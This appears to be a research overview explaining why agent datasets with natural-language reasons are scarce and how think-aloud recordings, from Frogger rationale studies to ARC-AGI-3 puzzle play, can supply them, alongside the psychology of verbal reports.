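# Explanation datasets for agents: why few exist and how think-aloud data fills the gap

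## Why records of actions rarely include reasons

An explanation dataset for agents records actions along with a reason for each in ordinary language. An agent here is any system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a game player, a driving system or a program that operates a computer. Researchers use these datasets to train explanation models, which take a situation and an action and produce a reason that a person can read. The motive is usually practical. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) describes people who work alongside a robot, for instance on a search-and-rescue mission. If the robot fails, they need to know why before they can decide whether to try again, train it further or report a fault to the manufacturer.

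Records of behaviour are plentiful, but few include the reasons for it, and most research groups that wanted both have had to produce their own data.

### One row of data, from Frogger

In the arcade game Frogger, the player guides a frog across a busy road and then across a river, hopping from log to log, to a landing spot at the top of the screen. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, treat the game as a small model of sequential decision-making because the player has to think ahead to choose a good move. An agent that plays Frogger follows a policy, a learned rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Each attempt, successful or not, produces a trajectory, the ordered sequence of the agent's observations and actions.

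Game software can save a trajectory without anyone's help. An explanation dataset needs a third entry in every row.

| Entry | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The objects on the grid, the frog's position, the lives left | The frog sits on a log, with another log nearby |
| Action | One of the moves the game allows | Left |
| Reason | A sentence in ordinary language | "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." |

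The action and the sentence come from *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019). A trained model generated the sentence, so it has the form of a player's reason but isn't one. The situation in the table is only an illustration. An earlier version of the system, from *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2018), represented the situation as a string of 261 symbols.

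The group calls such a sentence a rationale, which it defines as "an explanation that justifies an action based on how a human would think". By this definition, a rationale need not describe how the agent chose its move. The agent in these studies learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, and it favours the action with the highest estimate. That calculation includes no wish to reach the next log. In 2017 the group called these sentences "rationalizations", but by 2019 Ehsan and colleagues had dropped the word, partly because it suggests making excuses.

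Plausibility is how convincing a reason is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what caused the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that a reason can have either property without the other. For the Frogger agent, "the action had the highest Q value given this state" would be faithful but uninformative to most people. The sentence about the log is plausible. The paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, whose output will tend to sound convincing but is not guaranteed to be faithful.

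The reasons in existing datasets have come from several kinds of author:

- Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, watch a recording of somebody else's behaviour and write down why it probably happened.
- Experts write reasons from a trained knowledge of the task, about their own actions or another person's.
- People speaking as they act give live-collected rationales, usually by the think-aloud method, in which they say what they are thinking while they do the task.
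- Programs and language models generate synthetic rationales, either from fixed rules or from the recorded situation and action.

Whatever a person writes once the action is over counts as after-the-fact annotation.

### Why the reasons are missing

The simplest cause is that logging software captures only what passes through the machine, such as key presses, clicks and the picture on the screen, and thoughts don't. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) uses Amazon.com traffic logs with 230,965 actions by 3,526 shoppers. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write a reason for each action afterwards. Getting the shopper's own reason means interrupting the shopper, and nobody can do that at every click. For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a browser plug-in that occasionally asked people to explain their actions. They recorded 28,904 actions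 and 604 reasons, about one for every 48 actions.

Video games show a similar imbalance. *Lumine* (2025), from the ByteDance Seed team, used 1,731 hours of human gameplay and 15 hours of reasoning data, less than one per cent as much, to train an agent to play the commercial game Genshin Impact. Some of that gap is deliberate, since the agent reasons in words only when the situation calls for it.

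Not everyone agrees that the material is scarce. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), which proposes training agents on people's thoughts as well as their actions, describes such data as widely available and points to millions of hours of online video in which people talk while they do things. For example, a Minecraft player on YouTube may explain that she needs wood for a shelter before nightfall. But an ordinary video does not include her key presses, so a separate model has to infer her actions from the picture. Her commentary will also contain irrelevant speech, such as requests to subscribe to the channel. Hu and Clune think filtering can deal with this noise, and perhaps it can, but their own experiments used synthetic thoughts. They made these by translating into sentences the internal states of a program that solves a grid-world puzzle by fixed rules. Their claim of abundance therefore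 applies to raw narrated video, which someone still has to convert into dataset rows.

The reason for an action often can't be worked out from the action itself. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its study of people playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. A player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting to find out what pushing does, carrying out a solution she has already found, or acting on a false belief about the object. The key presses can be the same in all three cases. An annotator who sees only the recording has to guess, and the dataset doesn't distinguish wrong guesses from right ones. Later moves sometimes reveal the reason, but they can be just as ambiguous.

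Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Recon*, state the same difficulty in general form. They describe a person as a process that starts from a context $c$, goes through some unobserved reasoning $r^*$, and ends in an action $a^*$:

$$M_u^*(c, r^*(c)) \to a^*$$

Here $M_u^*$ stands for the person's own way of acting. A log records $c$ and $a^*$, but these two do not determine $r^*$, because many lines of reasoning lead from the same context to the same action. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a customer in a café who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" fits the order, but thirst would have led at least as naturally to water. "I like orange juice" is better because it explains why the customer chose this drink over the others, but it still may not be what the customer had in mind. Zhu and colleagues concede that their own method has this limit too, since it selects reasons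 by how well they predict the action, and good prediction does not establish that the selected reason was the real one.

When the agent is a machine, its learned policy usually has no reasons in words to record in place of a human's. In 2017 Ehsan and colleagues considered what an honest report from a Q-learning agent would contain. It could state that the action had the highest Q value. It could add that the agent computed this value by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. Either explanation would be true of nearly every move the trained agent makes, so a dataset built this way would have the same reason in almost every row.

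Agents built on large language models are a partial exception. Many of them produce text before they act, and developers can save this text along with the action. Liu, Warrier and colleagues gathered 250 publicly released trajectories from such agents, with reasoning records where available. This text is a reason in the sense of the third column, but the log alone is not enough to determine whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what caused the action.

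Reasons are also hard to record when actions come quickly. *Game-TARS* (2025), another ByteDance Seed project on game-playing agents, records an action every 50 to 100 milliseconds, and over 90 per cent of the recorded actions repeat the one before. A player's thinking changes far more slowly. Someone who decides to run to a tower and holds down a key for ten seconds produces between 100 and 200 actions from one intention. Asking for a reason at each action would be pointless. If researchers ask only once, they must decide which actions the reason covers, and whether it belongs to the moment when the player spoke or to a decision a few seconds earlier. Matching each reason to its action and observation is called time alignment. It is fairly easy in Frogger, because the frog moves one hop at a time and the game can wait while the player talks, but harder in driving, because a car in traffic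 can't stop for the driver to explain each decision.

According to *Game-TARS*, adding the reasons later does not solve the problem, because accurately reconstructing the player's real-time thinking is "nearly impossible". The paper cites earlier work for this claim and does not, in that passage, test it by comparing reconstructed thoughts with spoken ones. Even if the claim is too strong, reconstruction is still slow and error-prone because the actions are ambiguous.

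A research group that pays people to supply reasons still has to judge whether the reasons are any good, with no set of correct answers to compare them to. Two Frogger players can give different reasons for the same hop, and both can make sense. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that whether an explanation is appropriate is subjective, and a year earlier the group had written that for sequential decisions there is "often no clear guidance on what makes a good explanation". Their first experiment avoided this problem by using a grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences for given game situations. Because the researchers knew which rule belonged to which situation, they could check the model's output against the rules, which they could not normally have done with text collected directly from a crowd.

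*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) covers tasks with known answers, such as mathematics questions, which made it possible to discard every generated rationale that led to a wrong answer. This filter is easy to apply but crude, since bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right result. No equivalent exists for the frog, because the move has already happened and a poor explanation fits it as easily as a good one.

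Finally, a dataset built for one environment is rarely useful in another. The Frogger rows describe cars, logs and a frog's position on a grid, which doesn't help anyone training a shopping agent. *Game-TARS* attributes this to how developers define actions. They tend to give each game its own set of commands, so moving an agent to a new game means defining new actions, writing new software to carry them out and annotating new data. The ByteDance team instead expresses every action as keyboard and mouse input. This makes the action column uniform across games, but the reasons still refer to whatever is in each game.

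In robotics, even the actions vary, because a human hand and a robot arm do the same job with different movements. *EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by rewriting both kinds of movement as short phrases, such as "move forward 3 cm", and adding rationales about contact, geometry and object properties. Only some of the training examples have rationales, and these were written by a model that had been shown the correct action.

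### The contrast with text classification

Most of these difficulties disappear or shrink considerably when the task is to label a piece of text. Someone deciding whether a film review is positive reads it, picks a label and highlights the words that led to that choice. The same person makes the decision and explains it a few seconds later, with all the relevant information on one page. Nobody has to guess a stranger's intention or match the reason to a stream of actions.

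*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes two ways to build datasets with rationales. Annotators can add rationales to sentences that already have labels, or researchers can reuse word-level labels from another task as rationales. The e-SNLI dataset (Camburu et al., 2018) includes highlighted words that explain judgements about how the meaning of one sentence relates to another. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) uses 10,000 human-annotated rationales for a single task, matching numerical expressions by meaning.

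Text classification makes it easy to collect a label and its reason together, but paying for many thousands of these pairs is still a burden. For a second task, classifying the purpose of financial transactions, the same researchers had rationales for 1,000 examples and answers without rationales for another 40,000. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* covers 18 text datasets and uses rationales written by a language model, because human annotation on that scale is expensive.

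### Complaints about missing data since 2017

Researchers have noted the shortage for about as long as they have tried to train explanation models. In *e-QRAQ*, Rosenbaum, Gao and Klinger (2017) used short stories in which variables replace some of the characters' names. An agent asks who is behind a variable until it can answer a question about the story, and a simulator explains why each query was useful or useless. The researchers named "the lack of datasets containing supervised explanations", meaning examples paired with the explanations a model should learn to give, as one of the major obstacles to explanations in natural language. They noted that crowd workers had begun to add explanations to image datasets, but they knew of no question-answering or reasoning dataset that had them. They also doubted that crowd work would transfer easily, because writing explanations for many examples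 was difficult, tedious and hard to delegate to unskilled workers. So they had the simulator generate the explanations as a stopgap until a proper dataset or some other technique became available.

"There is no readily available dataset for the task of learning to generate explanations," Ehsan and colleagues wrote in 2018. The group's 2019 paper and Ehsan and Riedl's 2020 paper repeat the sentence almost word for word, though by then the group had its own corpus of over 2,000 explained Frogger moves. All three papers describe the starting point of the same project, so they are not independent surveys of the field.

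Better evidence comes from later researchers who listed the datasets they examined. Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to test whether language models can imitate a particular shopper, and they named the lack of public data with both actions and reasoning as a main obstacle. They compared 12 earlier sources of shopping and web data, the largest with 571 million entries, and found no rationales in any of them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *EgoTL* that 14 earlier collections of first-person video also had no rationales.

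As late as October 2026, Liu, Warrier and colleagues wrote that "existing human data rarely reveal what learners understand at each step". For example, the official release of human play on ARC-AGI-3 includes actions and outcomes but no spoken reasoning.

Nearly all of these statements come from people introducing their own datasets, who therefore have some interest in describing the alternatives as inadequate. They also chose which datasets to include in their comparison tables. Still, the complaint has narrowed over the years, as one would expect if the gap were real and slowly filling. In 2018 the claim was that no ready dataset existed for the task. By 2026 Liu, Warrier and colleagues could cite think-aloud records from number puzzles, chemistry exercises and household chores. They claimed a gap only in records of people exploring environments whose rules and goals they do not yet know,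 and they contributed 144 trajectories from 64 players to help fill it.

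## What thinking aloud can and cannot record

Think-aloud data can help train an explanation model only if what people say while they act is related to the thinking behind the action. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists doubted that it was. Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to rest on what an observer can measure, distrusted people's accounts of their own minds. Lashley wrote in 1923 that introspection might serve as a first survey of a problem, but objective measurement had to follow.

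Recent think-aloud studies still cite Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). Ericsson and Simon treated speech as behaviour, like an eye movement or a reaction time, and asked what a person must have in memory to say a particular thing. They did not claim that people observe their own minds accurately.

### What a person can put into words

In their model, short-term memory (now often called working memory) holds whatever a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once. Long-term memory holds far more, but storing and retrieving things takes time. A person can report what is in short-term memory at that moment and whatever she retrieves from long-term memory, but she can't report something she never attended to.

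Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can say "315" halfway through, because she has to remember 7 times 45 while she works out the rest. If she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from memory and she has no steps to report. As practice makes a longer task automatic, its intermediate steps also stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may have less to say than a beginner. A research group that wants both excellent play and full commentary from the same person may have to compromise.

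Ericsson and Simon sort verbal reports into three levels, according to how much extra mental work the speaker has to do.

| What the speaker does | Extra mental work | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: says words already in her mind, such as the steps of a sum | None | None |
| Level 2: puts an image or another wordless thought into words | Translation | Slower, otherwise unchanged |
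| Level 3: picks out certain thoughts, describes her own movements or explains her reasons | Filtering, self-observation or working out an answer | May change what she thinks and does |

Thinking aloud falls under Levels 1 and 2, while giving reasons falls under Level 3. A Frogger player who hops left without considering why has no reason in short-term memory to report. If a researcher asks for one, the player has to work it out, which takes attention away from the game. Ericsson and Simon write that for many activities, motives and reasons "may not be available directly or even at all".

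An explanation dataset needs reasons, but Ericsson and Simon found that people who are only thinking aloud generally don't give them. They say things like "three times four is twelve" or "let's see". The Frogger project got its reasons by asking players to justify their moves, which is a request for explanation in Ericsson and Simon's scheme.

The experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed mostly fit their predictions. In a 1973 study by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart, and 20 did the same task silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the talkers took about 50 per cent longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while working on two logic proofs with 64 who worked on them silently elsewhere, and found that both groups explored much the same routes. On a sliding-tile puzzle, however, talkers made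 more moves on the first several problems. Ericsson and Simon thought other differences in the set-up might explain this, since the silent group had typed its moves into a computer.

Asking for reasons had larger effects. Gagné and Smith (1962) had people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Those who had to state a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did much better on a harder puzzle afterwards. Wilder and Harvey (1971) found a similar reduction in moves when people stated their reasons silently to themselves. Searching for a reason seems to change behaviour, whether or not the person says it aloud.

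### Reports given during the task and afterwards

The model also predicts that reports get worse with delay. Immediately after a short task, some of what the person attended to is still in short-term memory. Later she has to retrieve it from long-term memory, and if she has done 50 similar trials she may confuse one with another. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" makes reports even worse, because she can answer it from her ideas about how people should do such tasks without recalling any particular trial.

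An unprompted report is better evidence of how someone solved a problem than a yes to a direct question. If a researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", meaning an intermediate goal, the person could say yes without remembering anything. If she mentions the subgoal unprompted while describing what she did, it is much harder to explain how she could know about it without having used it. Typing may also lose material. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1972 study by Silveira in which people gave different numbers and kinds of ideas in writing than in speech, apparently because they censored themselves as they wrote.

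Reports made during the task have gaps too. People tend to go quiet when a task demands their full attention, so a recording may have the least detail about the hardest decisions. They also tend to leave out thoughts that lead directly to an obvious action, which psychologists have observed even in chess grandmasters considering their moves. In a turn-based game, pausing briefly after each action to ask an open question might be a reasonable compromise. In a fast game or in traffic, speaking during the task and recalling it afterward both have serious weaknesses, and researchers have to choose between them.

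### Nisbett and Wilson's evidence against self-knowledge

The best-known case against asking people for their reasons is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which predates Ericsson and Simon's paper. It argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce their judgements and choices, so when asked why they did something, they give a plausible reason based on their beliefs about what usually causes such behaviour.

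In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous demonstration, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all of them said no, and many looked worried about the question. Nisbett and Wilson had found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments.

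Another experiment tested word associations. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean–moon", and later answered questions such as naming a detergent, where the expected answer was the brand Tide. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the rate of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports didn't match the actual influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for others far more students reported one than the cue could have affected.

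Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, people typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said the swinging cord had helped, even under persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

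Ericsson and Simon replied that misreports of this kind come from asking people about things they never attended to. The shoppers were not thinking about position, so they had nothing to remember and could only infer. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out an often overlooked result of Maier's, that the people who failed to mention the hint all described the solution as arriving in a single step. On this reading, the hint passed through short-term memory so briefly that some people lost it before they could report it. That explains why people left out the real hint. Explaining why they credited the useless one still requires Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people fill a gap with a plausible cause, which Ericsson and Simon's account of inference allows.

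The two papers therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest. Both argue that people asked for reasons afterwards often make an inference and report it as a memory. They still differ, mostly about what a researcher should ask for. Ericsson and Simon wanted to know what people were thinking, while Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know what caused their behaviour. A shopper who thinks aloud in front of the stockings might say that the last pair feels softer. Her report could be an accurate record of her thoughts and still omit the most important cause of her choice, the pair's position. An explanation model trained on many such reports would learn to talk about softness and never about position, so its explanations would be plausible but not faithful, even though the shoppers reported their own thoughts honestly.

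It is unclear how far the stocking result generalises. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. They also say that people will report accurately when the real cause is noticeable and is something one would expect to matter. Moving a frog out of the way of a truck seems to fit that description much better than choosing between identical stockings. People's reasons for moves in simple games are probably more trustworthy than the 1977 results would suggest, but probably less reliable when the moves come from habit, style or small preferences between similar options.

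The argument is still unsettled. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) described the 1977 article as perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but knew of no experimental programme that had continued its work. Philosophers still dispute what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who take it as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are wrong about what introspection was supposed to reveal.

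### Whether talking changes behaviour

Even an honest and complete report could mislead if having to talk changes how people act, an effect psychologists call reactivity. This matters for explanation datasets because the action in each row is meant to show how people normally act.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. The average effect of thinking aloud on performance was r = −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. This was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as whether the task was mainly visual. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts and actions, however, improved their performance. All the procedures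 tended to make people slower.

Ericsson was testing his own theory here, though the pattern matches what he and Simon had predicted three decades earlier. An average near zero can also hide exceptions in particular groups. Fox had reported one a year before in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010), where older adults did better on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, when they thought aloud.

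A study that finds no effect of thinking aloud may also have been too small to detect one. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think‐Alouds and Eye Tracking*, argue that researchers need an equivalence test to claim that thinking aloud changes nothing. Such a test checks whether any difference is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. They had advanced learners of English read short texts containing invented words, 28 thinking aloud and 46 in silence. Thinking aloud did not affect how well the learners understood the texts, but it slightly improved their recognition of the invented words.

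The improvement from explaining is the more awkward finding for dataset builders, because players asked to justify each move may play better and more deliberately than they otherwise would. That could be useful for training a strong agent, but it is a problem if the aim is to explain how people ordinarily play, since both the actions and the reasons come from an unusual situation.

### The Game of 24 with 640 speakers

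Older think-aloud studies often had only one or a few participants, because someone had to transcribe every recording and work out what each remark meant. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both jobs. Their task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They recruited 700 people online and asked 640 of them to say everything that went through their minds. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Every 20 seconds, software checked the microphone and told quiet participants to say more.

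Even so, the researchers had to discard 1,240 of the 6,400 recorded trials, nearly one in five, because they contained no relevant speech. Further exclusions left 4,947 trials from 541 people.

A speech-recognition model, Whisper, transcribed the recordings. It tends to produce stock phrases such as "Thank you" from silence, which the researchers had to filter out. A language model then turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search. As an invented example, suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 6. A player says "six plus four is ten, no", then "four times six is twenty-four", then "two minus one is one, times twenty-four". The graph starts at a point labelled {1, 2, 4, 6}. One branch leads to {1, 2, 10} and stops. The other goes to {1, 2, 24}, then {1, 24}, then {24}. If the player had wondered whether she could make 3 and 8, the graph would also have a backward arrow from 24 to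 that pair, marking it as a subgoal.

The language model wrote a short program that built the graph, and separate software checked the program for mistakes such as wrong sums or numbers that were no longer available. If the software found any, the model had up to five attempts to correct them. Some graphs still had errors at the end.

To measure accuracy, two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand. They compared graphs by counting the points and arrows that would have to change to turn one graph into the other, adjusted for size. All seven language models they tested agreed with the humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest. Its graphs usually captured the main path to the answer even where details differed, and it coded the whole dataset in under two hours for $74. At the human coders' pace, this would have taken about 816 hours.

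Wurgaft and colleagues could also check for reactivity. People who thought aloud solved 49 per cent of problems, against 53 per cent for a silent group given the same problems, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). They also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing how they reasoned. But with only 60 silent participants, a modest loss of accuracy remains quite possible, and the study does not rule it out by Godfroid and Spino's standard.

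The recordings show more about how people failed than the answers alone could. On problems that can only be solved with division, people succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent on the rest. Judging by their speech, 47 per cent of those who got such a problem wrong never tried division. A log of submitted answers would record that they failed but not that they hadn't considered the right operation. The graphs lose some of this detail. For example, the coding scheme had no way to represent one player's useful inference that "There has to be some multiplication here".

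### Using speech to choose between explanations of behaviour

If several lines of reasoning fit the same action, speech should help rule some out. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested this with 72 people who each made 19 choices between two gambles while thinking aloud. For each person, a language model wrote many small programs to predict that person's choices. The model received only the choices in one condition, and the choices and transcripts in the other. The researchers kept ten choices out of the model's prompt and used them to score the programs by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accurate prediction and penalises extra complexity.

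The transcripts led to better programs for 59.7 per cent of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). They also led to different kinds of program. Some programs compared the two gambles directly, by computing a value $U$ for each and taking the difference:

$$\Delta U = U_A - U_B$$

Some programs compared values directly. Others first transformed and combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble, then compared the results. A third family applied if-then rules. For 69.4 per cent of participants, the best program came from a different family once the model was given the transcripts. Among participants whose best program had compared values directly, 57 per cent now had a best program that combined values within each gamble first.

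The improved prediction is evidence that speech contains information about behaviour, because the programs were scored on how well they predicted choices, not on whether they agreed with the transcripts. The change of family is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues don't report how often two searches without transcripts would disagree for the same person, so some of the 69.4 per cent may be chance variation in what the language model wrote. In both conditions, the search also used the ten reserved choices to pick the best program, which somewhat inflates both scores. The transcripts did not improve prediction for about two in five participants.

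Speech can also contradict the obvious reading of an action log. Tutoring software often flags students who guess rapidly or keep requesting hints, and teachers and researchers tend to assume these students have stopped trying. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, recorded ten students thinking aloud while they solved chemistry problems. When the students appeared to be guessing, they often spoke at greater length and more often noticed their own mistakes, though they planned less. Evidence from ten students is only suggestive, but an annotator who saw only the clicks would probably have labeled many of these actions "not paying attention".

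### Speech recorded in games without instructions

The most direct application to agents is the ARC-AGI-3 dataset of Liu and colleagues. Unlike players of the Game of 24, its players start without knowing the rules or the goal. A silent replay from the official human release can show that a player walked up to an object and then away again. In the think-aloud data for one game, a player explains that they thought an object was a teleport pipe like the ones in Mario, then drops the idea after trying it.

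Liu and colleagues describe play as a loop. At each step $t$, the player combines a current understanding of the game, $W_t$, with everything that has happened so far, $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$. This produces an action $a_t$ and a revised understanding:

$$(a_t, W_{t+1}) = \text{Think}(W_t, \mathcal{T}_{\le t})$$

A replay contains the actions and the events. Speech is the best evidence available for $W_t$, though people voice only part of it.

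The researchers paid players through the recruitment site Prolific. Each player had ten minutes to finish a practice game while talking. Only those who finished went on to play three games, with up to an hour for each. The researchers told players to say everything that came to mind. After about ten seconds of silence, an on-screen reminder to keep talking appeared, with no advice about the game. The resulting dataset has 136,876 actions in 144 completed trajectories, from 64 people across 25 games. That is about 950 actions per trajectory, so a single remark usually has to cover a run of moves. The software recorded actions and audio together, so the two can be aligned by time.

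The instructions told players that the researchers cared mainly about how detailed their "think-aloud explanation" was. This wording is less than ideal because some players may have taken it as a request to explain. If so, the earlier research suggests they would have played more carefully than usual. A comparison with the official release, which covers the same games, might reveal such an effect, but Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

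To study what players understood, the researchers first listed 354 rules built into the games, for example that clicking a green support removes it. They then added code that detects when each rule first takes effect. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts alongside the actions and marked when each player first showed an understanding of each rule. Sometimes the only spoken sign was an exclamation, and the model had to infer the rest from what the player did next. The researchers checked 100 of these labels and found 97 correct. They also checked 30 labels for the purpose of an action, such as testing an idea or pursuing a goal, and all were correct. Both samples are small compared with the number of labels.

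### Comparing the players with language models

Liu and colleagues compared the human recordings with the public records of language-model agents playing the same games. Most of their comparisons use 119 successful trajectories from three harnesses (software that gives a model tools such as memory and planning).

| What the records contain | People | Language models with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
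| Trajectories with a qualitative description of a rule | 72 of 144 (50.0%) | 17 of 119 (14.3%) |
| Trajectories with an analogy from outside the game | 37 of 144 (25.7%) | 26 of 119 (21.8%) |
| Wrong conclusions about a rule | 15 | 593 |
| Occasions of not understanding a rule and having no explanation | 79 | 29 |

A qualitative description gives a rough account of how something works without the details. One player said that an enemy follows the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without mentioning how long the enemy waits before it moves. A language-model agent in the same game listed an enemy's five row positions and worked out that its round trip took eight moves. The data supports the claim that people's records contain rough sketches and language models' records contain exact rules, but not the stronger claim that they think this way.

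Part of the difference comes from the harnesses. One of the three, Schema, has the model write an executable program that simulates the game, and another, OPINE-World, also builds a model of the game and checks it against replays. A program needs exact numbers to simulate an enemy's movement, while a person thinking aloud can just say that the enemy follows "roughly" behind. The form of the record may also explain the errors. A player who holds a false belief for ten seconds may never mention it, while an annotator can find every belief that an agent writes into its notes and code. Liu and colleagues make this point about the 593 wrong conclusions. Related work on chemistry tutoring found that language models are too coherent and wordy when they imitate students thinking aloud, which suggests that the two kinds of record would differ even if people and agents were given the same instruction.

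The clearest evidence that the form of a record matters comes from one model in two configurations. GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 games with the standard software and all 25 with a version that preserves more of its reasoning between steps. The public records showed that it had recognised 77.5 per cent of the rules in the standard version, but only 41.2 per cent in the more successful one. Presumably Astra understood the rules at least as well in the more successful version, but the public record contained less of what it had worked out.

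Human silence causes the same problem on a smaller scale. People's speech and behaviour showed that they had recognised 78.1 per cent of the main rules they could have observed. The other 400 or so cases lacked enough evidence either way, even though all of these players finished the game. Only 228 of 1,057 completed levels had evidence that the player had understood all the main rules introduced by that point. If this dataset were turned into training rows, many actions would have no recorded reason, and a model asked to fill the gaps would be guessing.

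Another limit is that all the human trajectories come from people who finished the game. Giving up ended the session, so players who held a false belief until they quit are missing, which may help to explain why only 15 wrong conclusions appear in 144 trajectories. Having to think aloud probably narrows the group further. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports that, in four online studies with 314 participants, 50 per cent of people asked to think aloud dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of those who only had to share their screens.

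The annotation also adds some uncertainty. The comparison of 50.0 and 14.3 per cent depends on the label "qualitative description", but Liu and colleagues report no separate accuracy check for that label. GPT-5.6 Sol helped produce the labels and also played in some of the harness trajectories. The exploration labels seem to work differently for people and language models. Exploration without a particular hypothesis made up 40.6 per cent of people's information-seeking actions and 10.7 per cent of the models'. But 35.5 per cent of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes, compared with 0.1 per cent of people's, and some of those combinations may include this kind of exploration.

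## Frogger: training a model on players' spoken reasons

From 2017 to 2019, researchers led from the Georgia Institute of Technology recorded people thinking aloud as they played Frogger and used the speech to train an explanation model. The project began nine years before the ARC-AGI-3 recordings and is among the early attempts to use think-aloud data this way. Frogger's rules and goal are obvious to the player, so the researchers could concentrate on getting a reason for each move and teaching a network to produce similar reasons.

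### The argument for human-sounding reasons

The project starts from Ehsan and colleagues' 2017 argument that people generally don't understand how their own brains work, so when they explain a decision they probably invent something plausible on the spot. Nisbett and Wilson had used much the same idea to warn about self-reports, but Ehsan and colleagues were more optimistic. They reasoned that people accept such explanations from each other and get some insight from them, so similar explanations might also help people who work with machines.

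They also expected practical benefits. Someone with no training in computer science can follow a reason in ordinary language, and may trust a machine more if it sounds human. A network can also produce a sentence while the agent is still acting, whereas an accurate technical account may take longer to produce and much longer to understand.

This approach sacrifices some accuracy, which the group acknowledged from the start. In 2018 Ehsan and colleagues wrote that rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process of an agent", which they softened in 2019 to "do not necessarily reveal". In 2017 they acknowledged that a rationale could sometimes harm a person trying to understand the algorithm, and recommended adding slower, more technical explanations where accuracy matters.

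The strength of the argument depends on how the listener wants to use the reason. The 2018 paper is about computer-controlled companions in video games, whose unexpected behaviour can frustrate players. A slightly wrong reason from a companion does little harm. The 2017 paper is mainly about people who work alongside a robot or another autonomous system and have to fix the problem when it fails. A convincing reason that has nothing to do with the failure could lead them to make the wrong repair.

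### A grammar built from 12 players' speech

For the 2017 study, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 12 people online from Asia, Europe and North America. Each played the same level while voicing their thoughts as if speaking to another person. Afterwards, each player uploaded the recording to a transcription service and used the transcript and their memory to match the important remarks to particular actions and stages of the game, such as the stretch with cars. This produced 225 pairs of action and reason, about 19 per player.

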